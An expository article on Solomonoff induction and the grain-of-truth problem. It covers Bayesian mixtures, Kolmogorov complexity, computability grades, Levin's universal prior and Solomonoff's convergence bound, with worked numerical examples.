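# Solomonoff Induction and the Grain-of-Truth Problem

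## Background: Bayesian prediction, computability and repeated games

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff set out in the early 1960s. It considers every computable way a stream of data could have arisen and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its guarantees assume that the true source of the data is one of these candidates. That assumption is hard to meet when the data come from other agents who are themselves predicting and planning, a difficulty that game theorists call the grain-of-truth problem. Stating the problem precisely requires some Bayesian statistics and theory of computation, and a little game theory.

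### Predicting one symbol at a time

Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that anything a computer can store can be encoded as a sequence of bits, so almost any learning problem amounts to predicting how a sequence will continue. A predictor sees the symbols so far, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, sees which one arrives, and repeats.

A hypothesis here is a probability distribution over whole data sequences. It gives every finite string x a probability that the data begin with x. The predicted probability that the symbol a comes next after x is the probability of "x followed by a" divided by the probability of x. Multiplying these one-step predictions together gives the probability of the whole string. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, contrast two simple cases. Under the hypothesis that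 a coin is fair, the next toss is heads with probability 1/2 whatever came before. If the hypothesis is instead that a deck of cards is in a known order, the cards already on the table determine the next card with certainty.

A Bayesian predictor starts with a class of hypotheses and gives each one a prior weight, a positive number that measures belief before any data arrive. The weights sum to one. The mixture, usually written ξ, is the weighted average of all the hypotheses ν in the class:

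ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

The Bayesian predicts with the mixture. After the data x, each hypothesis has a posterior weight:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one.

Take a coin and two hypotheses: "fair", with heads at probability 1/2, and "biased", with heads at probability 3/4. Each starts with weight 1/2. The mixture's probability for heads on the first toss is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625. If heads comes up, the posterior weight of "biased" is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, and the next prediction uses the new weights. Three tosses that come up heads, heads, tails give these numbers:

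| Toss | Mixture's probability for it | Log loss (bits) | Weight of "fair" afterwards | Weight of "biased" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| heads | 0.625 | 0.68 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| heads | 0.650 | 0.62 | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| tails | 0.327 | 1.61 | 0.471 | 0.529 |

Log loss, in the third column, is the usual score for such predictions. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that arrived. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit and 1/1024 gives ten bits. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss, here 2.91 bits, depends only on the probability the predictor gave to the whole string. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) treats this total as a code length, the number of bits a compressor built on the predictor would need for the data. Developers also minimise log loss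 when they train large language models to predict the next token, as Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) note in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*.

On these three tosses "fair" alone would have lost 3 bits and "biased" alone 2.83, so the mixture came within a tenth of a bit of the better hypothesis, even though the better one was not specified in advance. In general, the mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) for every string x. This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of ν by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, however long the data run. This limit is one bit for a prior weight of 1/2 and ten bits for a prior weight of 1/1024.

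If each hypothesis's prior weight is its actual chance of being true, no predictor has a lower expected excess loss than the mixture, which averages the hypotheses using those weights. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) restates this classical result.

All of this depends on the choice of hypothesis class. A hypothesis with prior weight zero keeps weight zero forever, because the posterior formula only multiplies the old weight. Leike notes that no evidence can then raise its weight, which is bad if the hypothesis is true. But the weights must sum to one, so, as Rathmanner and Hutter point out, each needless hypothesis added to be safe takes weight from the ones that matter and raises the upper bound on the loss.

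### Programs as bit strings

The phrase "every computable hypothesis" requires a definition of computing. The standard definition uses the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, and the table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and whether it halts. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine. Its input, called the program, is a string of bits that encodes both the machine to imitate and the data to run it on. An ordinary computer would be a universal machine if its memory were unlimited.

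The theory usually uses prefix-free programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The machine can then tell where a program ends without a separate end mark. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set. If 11 were added, the set would no longer be prefix-free, because 110 begins with 11.

If each program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ), the weights of all the programs in a prefix-free set sum to at most one. This is Kraft's inequality. The proof treats the weights as probabilities. If fair coin tosses determine the bits of the input tape, the tape begins with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). It cannot begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be a prefix of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most one. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2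 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. If every binary string counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, because the 2^ℓ strings of each length ℓ would contribute 1.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A long run of zeros has low complexity, while the shortest description of an irregular string is in effect the string itself, as Hutter explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). A program that prints a million zeros needs little more than the number one million, which takes fewer than 30 bits plus a constant, by a bound in Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006). But fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs.

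Switching universal machines changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity K by at most the length of a translator between the machines, which is the same for all strings. A hypothesis also has a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−K) sum to at most one, so they can serve as prior weights. Solomonoff's prior uses weights of this kind.

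No program can calculate K for every string, because no program can solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose that some program H solved it in every case. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "loops". H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. The halting problem also affects a search for the shortest description of a string, because some shorter candidates will still be running and no general method can determine whether one of them will eventually print the string.

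### Three grades of computability

Some quantities that no program can compute exactly can still be approximated, and the quality of the approximation matters a lot. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) sets out the grades of approximation.

A number or function is computable if a program can produce its value or, when the value has endless digits, approximate it to any desired precision. Wyeth and colleagues prefer the word "estimable" for the second case. The square root of 2 is computable, and so is every entry in the coin table.

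A real number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce an increasing sequence of estimates that converges to it, even if the program can't tell how close each estimate is. An example is the probability that a universal machine halts when its input comes from coin tosses, which is the total weight of all halting programs. We can approximate this probability by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a total when it halts, a method that *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses for a similar sum. The total is always a correct lower bound, but it may be far from the true value, because a two-bit program that has already run for a long time could still halt and add 1/4.

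Limit computability is a weaker requirement still. A program must produce a series of guesses that converges to the true value, but the guesses may go up as well as down, and there is no known rate of convergence. For example, the share of the halting weight that belongs to programs whose first bit is 0 is a ratio of two rising totals, so estimates of it can rise and fall before they converge. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any point and gives an answer close to the truth if it has run long enough. They regard limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot even approximate anything beyond it. Bayesian predictions are also ratios, ξ(xa) divided by ξ(x), so a mixture that programs can approach only from below may yield predictions that are merely limit computable.

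### Agents, environments and repeated games

A predictor receives the same data whatever it forecasts, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that it tries to make large over time. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action.

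Since the interaction may never end, the rewards need weights that keep their sum finite. The common choice is to multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A Bayesian agent has a prior over environments, and its Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected discounted reward under the mixture of environments weighted by that prior.

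Game theorists study the same situation with several agents, but use different terms. They say "strategy", "player" and "payoff" where researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, say "policy", "agent" and "reward". The terms correspond because, as Wyeth and colleagues explain, a game and all the other players' strategies together form an environment for each player.

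Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every day, and each must keep left or keep right. Both get reward 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. A best response is a policy that does at least as well as any alternative against the policies the other agents are using. The best response to a driver who always keeps left is to always keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. The drivers are in a Nash equilibrium if both always keep left, or if both always keep right. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing its own policy alone. If one driver always keeps left and the other keeps left with probability 0.99 each day, the second driver could gain 0.01 by always keeping left, so the pair is in epsilon-Nash equilibrium for epsilon = 0.01.

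Because the drivers meet repeatedly, their policies can react to the past. If each driver takes the side the other took the day before, and they begin on opposite sides, they swap every day and never match. A driver who had worked out the other's rule could keep to the same side for one day, and the two would match from then on. Working out the rule is a sequence prediction problem in which the hypotheses are policies for the other driver. The definition of Nash equilibrium omits this step and only requires each policy to be a best response to the other. Wyeth and colleagues object that it gives no reason why players who are uncertain about one another should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

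Rathmanner and Hutter recommend that an ideal Bayesian use the smallest class of hypotheses that contains the truth, but they concede that a predictor meant for every problem can rule out almost no hypotheses. Even a very large class may not include other agents like the Bayesian itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, plans under a prior that covers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. Leike notes that this prior therefore doesn't cover an environment that contains a second AIXI.

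## An alternating sequence: what a Bayesian loses when the true pattern is not among its hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor is given the sequence 0101010101…, which alternates forever. Each of its hypotheses models the bits as flips of a coin that gives 1 with a fixed probability θ, whatever came before, so none of them is the alternating rule. The predictor's prior is uniform over θ from 0 to 1.

A coin with bias θ gives a string of n₁ ones and n₀ zeros the probability θ^n₁ · (1−θ)^n₀. Averaging this over all θ gives the mixture's probability for a string of length n = n₁ + n₀, which *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* works out as

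ξ(x) = n₁! · n₀! / (n+1)!

The first ten bits contain five ones and five zeros, so their probability is 5! · 5! / 11! = 14,400 / 39,916,800 = 1/2772. The log loss is log₂ 2772, or about 11.4 bits. For the first 100 bits the probability is 50! · 50! / 101!, and the loss is about 103 bits.

Guessing 1/2 every time would have given a total loss of 10 bits over the first 10 symbols and 100 bits over the first 100, so the predictor does slightly worse than guessing. It uses Laplace's rule, which gives probability (n₁+1)/(n+2) that the next bit is 1, where n₁ is the number of ones among the n bits seen so far. When the counts of zeros and ones are equal, this probability is 1/2. When there is one more zero than ones, the next bit is always 1, but the rule favours 0: it gives the correct value probability 1/3 for the second bit, 2/5 for the fourth and 3/7 for the sixth. The rule never gives the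 correct bit a probability above 1/2, however long the pattern lasts.

### Adding the missing rule

Now add one hypothesis, "the bits alternate, starting with 0", with prior weight 1/1024, and leave the other 1023/1024 to the coins. The new rule gives the observed bits probability 1, so the new mixture's probability for the first ten bits is

1/1024 + (1023/1024) · (1/2772) = 1.369/1024

The loss is 10 − log₂ 1.369, or about 9.55 bits. The rule's posterior weight is its share of the total, 1/1.369, or about 0.73. The same calculation at other lengths gives this table:

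| Bits seen | Loss with coins only | Loss with the rule added | Posterior weight of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 7.13 | 6.95 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 9.30 | 8.61 | 0.381 |
| 10 | 11.44 | 9.55 | 0.730 |
| 20 | 21.89 | 10.00 | 0.9997 |
| 100 | 103.01 | 10.00 | 1.0000 |

The last two losses in the third column are just under 10 before rounding. The loss in this column can never exceed 10, because the rule alone contributes 1/1024 to the mixture's probability at every length.

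If the rule is false, including it adds very little to the predictor's loss. The first repeated bit eliminates it, and the predictor has then lost at most log₂(1024/1023), about 0.0014 bits, more than it would have with coins alone.

### A bound that holds on every sequence

The limit of 10 bits is an instance of a general bound. By dominance, a mixture loses at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits more than a hypothesis ν with prior weight w(ν). This extra loss is the mixture's regret relative to ν. The alternating rule has no loss on its own sequence, so all of the mixture's loss there is regret. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the bit that arrives a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can make this mistake at most ten times.

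Dominance holds for every string, so the bound applies wherever the data came from. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) even lets an adversary choose the sequence. But the weight w(ν) has to be positive, and a uniform prior gives no single value of θ positive weight. The coin predictor's regret relative to a fair coin therefore keeps growing, from 1.4 bits after ten symbols to 3.0 after a hundred. This growth is only logarithmic, about one more bit each time the data quadruple, and Hutter gives a similar bound for most classes with continuous parameters. In the long run, then, not knowing a parameter adds little loss per symbol, while lacking the alternating rule adds about one bit for every symbol.

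### When forecasts merge

A bound on total loss doesn't directly settle whether the predictor's forecasts of the distant future become accurate. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this in 1962. Let P be the distribution that generates the data and Q the one the predictor uses. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that has positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. These events can concern the whole infinite sequence, such as "the bits alternate forever".

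If this condition holds, the forecasts merge. As data accumulate, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, given the data so far, shrinks to zero with probability one under P. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, adds that if each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, the gap shrinks to zero with probability one under both.

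A mixture that contains P meets the condition, because dominance holds for events as well as for strings. Hutter gives a short proof of merging for deterministic sequences. The mixture's probability for the first n bits never rises as n grows and never falls below the prior weight of the true rule, so it converges to a positive limit. The ratio of a later value to an earlier one therefore approaches 1. That ratio is the probability the mixture gives, at the earlier time, to all the bits in between. In the example, the true rule has prior weight 1/1024 and the mixture's probability for the first ten bits is 1.369/1024, so after ten bits the mixture already gives probability 0.73 to the alternation continuing forever.

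The coins-only predictor gives endless alternation probability zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. A less obvious failure occurs with a coin that always lands 1. The value θ = 1 is in the class, but the uniform prior gives this point no weight. After a thousand ones, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 1001/1002, which is nearly right. But it gives a probability of only about 1/1000 that the next million bits will all be ones, and zero that ones will continue forever. Hutter fixes this by putting half of the prior on θ = 1. The probability of endless ones after n ones is then (n+1)/(n+2).

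*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on a Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only somebody's beliefs. It says that a person who holds P is certain that Q's forecasts will approach their own. The regret bound doesn't have this limitation, because it holds on each sequence separately.

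### When the truth is missing

Statisticians call a class of hypotheses misspecified if none of its members generated the data. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), the posterior then concentrates, under regularity conditions, on the member closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with that member instead of the truth, and collecting more data generally doesn't eliminate it.

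The coin predictor behaves this way. Its best available hypothesis is the fair coin, which predicts no better than guessing, yet the posterior over θ narrows around 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 100 bits and 0.005 after 10,000.

Sometimes the posterior doesn't even settle on the best member. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tossed a fair coin to generate each pair of numbers X and Y. On heads, they drew X at random between −1 and 1 and set Y to pure noise around zero. On tails, they set both to zero. The Bayesian had to predict Y from X using polynomials of various degrees. Every hypothesis assumed that the noise was equally large at every X, which was false because half the points had no noise.

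The best hypothesis in the class was the flat line Y = 0, and the simplest model, which contained it, had substantial prior weight. But as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to increasingly complex curves, which predicted Y badly as measured by squared error. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the equal-noise assumption held, the same method worked very well.

This result is compatible with the regret bound. An average of many curves need not resemble any one of them, and here the average had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though its squared error was bad. Raising the likelihoods to a power below one, about 0.4 here, slowed the updating and largely repaired the predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that further study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur in real data. Their evidence comes from simulations, but Grünwald and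 Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, had already proved that such a failure can last forever in a more artificial problem. In that problem, the prior includes a classifier that errs 20% of the time, yet the Bayesian's error rate can stay near 36% however much data it sees.

For some uncountable classes of hypotheses, if the truth lies outside the class, every mixture of the members does much worse than the best member, even though some other predictor does about as well as the best member. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, therefore recommends choosing a class large enough to include the truth, even if this makes the worst case harder to predict.

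### Two reasons to include every computable hypothesis

A Bayesian who adds the alternating rule may next meet a sequence that is still missing from the hypotheses, such as 001001001… or the binary digits of π. The class of all computable hypotheses contains every sequence that a program can print, including these two, and every random process whose probabilities a program can calculate. Programs are finite strings of bits, so the class is countable and every member can have a positive weight (Solomonoff's weights shrink with program length). The regret bound and the merging theorem then apply to each member.

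In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) distinguishes two defenses of this choice. One is that a mixture over all computable hypotheses is reliable, since it converges to the right predictions whenever the data come from a computable process. This is a strong reason to use the mixture if the world is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it is, on the grounds that they know of no uncomputable physical system.

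The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Known physical systems are evidence against him, but they can't settle the matter. Any finite string of data is the output of some program, so finite data can never show that its source is uncomputable.

The defence from optimality builds on Schervish's point. Nature need not be computable, but the methods people can run are. Each of them corresponds to a member of the mixture, so by the regret bound none can beat the mixture by more than a fixed number of bits on any sequence, computable or not. If no program can print the digits of a coin's bias, the true hypothesis is outside the class. But Laplace's rule is computable and predicts such a coin well, so, as Hutter shows, the mixture does too, with at most a constant extra loss. Sterkenburg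 compares this reasoning to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction succeeds if any method does.

Optimality is the safer defence, but it is a weaker guarantee. If every computable method fails on a sequence, the mixture may fail too. The guarantee also concerns total log loss, and the regression example shows that a predictor can do well on that score and badly on another. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture may not converge on a sequence even when one of its members does. The comparison with computable methods is also awkward, because an argument of Hilary Putnam's implies that the mixture is not computable, so people cannot run it.

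The philosopher Colin Howson held that every prior embodies an assumption about the world that suits some circumstances and not others, and that nothing can justify it absolutely. He is right about the reliability defence, which assumes that the source is computable, though this is a far weaker assumption than that the source is a coin. The optimality defence needs no assumption about the source, but Howson's point still applies to how long learning takes, because that depends on the weights. If the alternating rule had weight 2^(−1000) instead of 1/1024, its posterior would stay below one half for nearly a thousand bits, and until then the predictor would do little better than the coins alone. The bound would still hold, with 1000 in place of 10.

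The no-free-lunch theorems seem to threaten any universal method. Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example in which an unknown function f maps the numbers 0 to 18 into the same range, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. For each of the 19 possible values of f(0), exactly 19^15 functions fit the data. If all functions are equally likely, the data therefore give no reason to prefer the natural guess, f(x) = x and so f(0) = 0, over any other value of f(0). Past success doesn't help either, because inferring which kinds of function tend to turn up is another learning problem of the same form.

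Ebtekar and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it sets the wrong standard. Most of those functions look random, and a predictor could predict one only if its values were written in beforehand. They propose to measure regret only against accessible predictors, which a short program can produce from the information already at hand. They concede that this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, only that no realistic alternative would have done much better.

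The regret bound is consistent with the theorem. Every predictor loses at least n bits on average over all n-bit strings, as the theorem would suggest. The mixture contains the fair coin, so it loses at most n bits plus a constant on any such string, and far less on the rare strings that a short program can predict.

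## Solomonoff's universal prior: predicting any computable sequence

A mixture over all computable hypotheses needs a positive weight for each one, and Solomonoff based these weights on program length. The idea goes back to the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference, where John McCarthy suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues does not fit this description. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, McCarthy then wondered whether a machine that had printed the start of the sequence would also print a reasonable continuation, but the discussion went no further.

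In a 1960 technical report sent to Air Force contractors, Solomonoff proposed giving a sequence probability 2^(−n) if the shortest program that prints it has n bits. This formula had several faults. The probabilities of all binary strings add up to infinity, every probability is a power of two, and a sequence with many short programs gets no more probability than a sequence with one. The probabilities also depend on the choice of computer. Solomonoff addressed that dependence by proving what is now called the invariance theorem, and patched the other faults as best he could. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he described four models of prediction, admitted that few of the results were rigorous, and left open whether the models were equivalent.

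Andrei Kolmogorov discovered algorithmic complexity independently of Solomonoff in 1963 and 1964, while working on information and randomness. His student Leonid Levin gave the universal prior its rigorous form, which he published with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970 and developed in his 1971 dissertation. In 1978 Solomonoff used Levin's framework to prove that the prior's predictions converge to the truth whenever a computable process generates the data.

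### Coin flips as programs

Levin's version runs on a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time and can never change a bit it has written. It need not halt, so a program for the alternating sequence can keep printing forever. A universal monotone machine imitates any other monotone machine if the input begins with a code for that machine.

Now let fair coin flips supply the input. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

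M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p for x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program p is minimal for x if reading p makes the machine print something that begins with x, and reading any shorter beginning of p does not. If the sum included programs that aren't minimal, it would count the same sequence of coin flips many times, because adding bits to the end of a program for x gives another program for x.

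A toy machine with five programs shows how the sum works. After reading the program 0, the machine copies all further coin flips to the output, which makes the output random.

| Code | Length | Output | Share of M(010) | Share of M(0101) | Share of M(0100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | copies the remaining flips | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 2 | 010101… forever | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 110 | 3 | 000000… forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
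| 1110 | 4 | 010, then nothing | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1111 | 4 | 01000100… forever | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Total | | | 7/16 | 9/32 | 3/32 |

The copying program contributes 1/16 to M(010) because the flips must come up 0 and then 0, 1, 0, a minimal program of four bits. The total for 010 is 7/16, or about 0.44.

After the data 010, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (9/32) / (7/16) = 9/14, or about 0.64, and the probability that it is 0 is 3/14, or about 0.21. These add up to 12/14, and the remaining 2/14 is the posterior weight of the program that prints 010 and then nothing more. If the next bit is 1, only the alternating program and the copying program remain consistent with the data. The alternating program then has posterior weight 8/9, and the probability that the bit after that is 0 is 17/18.

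Solomonoff's 1960 formula counted only the shortest program for each string. On the toy machine, that rule gives 1/4 to 010, 1/4 to 0101 and 1/16 to 0100. After 010, the next bit would then be 1 with probability 1 and 0 with probability 1/4, which add up to more than one. Summing over all programs fixes this. For long strings, though, the sum stays fairly close to its largest term. If Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, Gács and Vitányi put −log₂ M(x) between Km(x) − 2 log₂ Km(x) and Km(x). When the shortest program has 1,000 bits, all the other programs together raise the probability by a factor of about a million at most, or 20 bits out of 1,000.

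### Why the mixture runs over semimeasures

One can also build the prior directly as a Bayesian mixture. The natural class to mix would be the computable measures, where a measure is a hypothesis that loses no probability, so that ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x) for every string x. Solomonoff considered this mixture in 1964, but no program can list the computable measures, so no program can add them up.

Sterkenburg explains the obstacle with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return a value for every input. Then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 is also computable and returns a value for every input, but it differs from each f_n at the input n, so the list is incomplete. A similar argument works for measures. The argument fails if the list may include functions whose programs run forever on some inputs. If f_n(n) never returns a value, neither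 does g(n), so g can be on the list without contradiction.

Levin did the same for probabilities by enlarging the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. These need only satisfy ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), and a program need only approximate them from below. A program can list this larger class by going through all programs, treating each one's output as a series of rising estimates, and accepting an increase only if the accepted estimates still satisfy the inequality. This check may delay some estimates of a genuine semimeasure, but it doesn't change their limit. It also makes the accepted estimates from every other program satisfy the inequality, so the list contains all the lower semicomputable semimeasures and nothing else.

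The mixture over this class is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. This mixture dominates every member of the class and is itself a member. Levin (1971), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, points out that the computable measures have no such member, since no computable measure dominates all the others.

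The drawback is that some probability is missing, because the mixture has to include programs that stop producing output. Excluding them would require solving the halting problem. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg objects that a binary sequence could encode its own end, so no separate allowance is needed. He treats semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class with a universal member. His reading seems safer, since semimeasures were admitted to solve the listing problem, not to account for sequences that end.

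### How closely the two constructions agree

On the toy machine, the two constructions give the same numbers. Each code selects a hypothesis and gives it weight 2^(−length), and any later flips supply the hypothesis's randomness. On a universal monotone machine, the first flips likewise select a machine to simulate, so M is a weighted average of the output distributions of all monotone machines.

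These output distributions include every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν. Levin's proof treats the coin flips as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1. Whenever the estimate of ν(x) rises, the machine assigns x another piece of the interval, equal in length to the rise. The new piece lies inside the region assigned to each string that x extends and outside the region assigned to any string that conflicts with x. The machine prints x once the flips have placed the point inside x's region, which happens with probability ν(x).

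Both constructions therefore average over the same class and differ only in their weights. M and ξ both belong to the class and dominate everything in it, so each is at least a fixed positive fraction of the other on every string. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, treat the constant factor as irrelevant and use one letter for both. Sterkenburg also shows that the coin-flip priors of all universal monotone machines are exactly the mixtures given by all computable weightings of the class. The weights 2^(−K) are not computable, so this exact result does not cover them, and only the agreement up to a constant factor remains.

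### The invariance theorem

The coin-flip prior depends on which universal machine reads the flips. Let U and V be two universal monotone machines, and let r be the code that makes U imitate V. Then, for every string x,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(r)) · M_V(x)

The inequality holds because the flips begin with r with probability 2^(−ℓ(r)), and from then on U behaves exactly as V would. Swapping U and V gives the same inequality with another code in place of r. If r has 500 bits, then by the regret bound a predictor based on U loses at most 500 bits more in total than one based on V, on any sequence of any length.

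The theorem bounds the ratio of two probabilities but does not make the predictions equal. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A perverse choice of machine can also make the constant arbitrarily large.

### Solomonoff normalisation

Solomonoff welcomed Levin's framework but disliked the missing probability. His remedy was to divide the two next-bit probabilities by their sum at every step:

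N(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

After 010, the toy machine's predictions are 9/14 and 3/14, and dividing each by their sum, 12/14, gives 3/4 and 1/4. Multiplying the normalized predictions for the successive bits of a string x gives N(x), where N is a proper measure. The division never lowers a prediction, so N(x) ≥ M(x) for every x, and N dominates everything that M dominates.

However, unlike M, N is not lower semicomputable, and Solomonoff argued about this for years with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay. Around 1992 Solovay proved that every way of turning M into a measure changes the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. In response, Solomonoff proved in 2008 that, on data from a computable measure, the expected size of these changes under his own method falls quickly to zero. Gács and Vitányi find the normalised theory less elegant,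 but they see no strong reason to insist on lower semicomputability when the aim is prediction. Their view is reasonable, because even without normalisation the predictions are only limit computable.

### The convergence bound and its proof

Suppose that a computable measure μ generates a sequence of bits. At each step, let y be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let z be the probability that the universal prior assigns to the same event. The prediction error is the difference y − z. Solomonoff's theorem limits the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence:

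expected sum of (y − z)² ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

The short proof by Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, compares the squared error at each step with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss. In natural logarithms, the divergence is

d = y · ln(y/z) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

The squared error satisfies 2(y − z)² ≤ d. To see this, hold y fixed and let z vary. The difference d − 2(y − z)² is zero at z = y, and its slope is

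(z − y) · (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4)

Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until z reaches y and rises afterwards, so it never drops below zero. The inequality also holds when the prior's probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to less than 1, because a prior that assigns 0 a probability below 1 − z has an expected extra loss larger than d.

The next step is to add up the extra losses. Over the first n bits, their expected total is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)), where x is the string of those n bits. By dominance, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), so this logarithm is at most K(μ) · ln 2 for every x. Twice the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2 for every n. This bound is for M with the weights 2^(−K), and the coin-flip version adds a constant number of bits to K(μ) in the bound.

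An infinite sum of squares is finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so with probability one the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence that alternates between random bits and the binary digits of π. The universal prior's probabilities approach 1/2 at the random positions and 1 for the correct digit at the others. The measure μ may also be a statistician's computable prior. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* therefore describes the universal prior as a single distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

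### What the bound is worth in numbers

For a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 34.7. An error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,470. For errors larger than 0.01, the limit is about 347,000.

These figures are averages over the sequences that μ might produce, but a sequence is very unlikely to exceed them by much. A sharper inequality in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* implies that, for the normalised prior, the probability of 9,000 or more errors above 0.1 is less than 1 in 20,000.

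If the source is deterministic, the regret bound is tighter. With K(μ) = 100, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. If the source is random, even someone who knows μ will guess some bits wrong. Hutter shows that the universal predictor makes at most 2H + 2√(E·H) more wrong guesses than that person, where E is the person's expected number of wrong guesses and H is at most K(μ) · ln 2. With K(μ) = 100 and E equal to one million, that is at most about 16,800 more wrong guesses, an increase of 1.7%.

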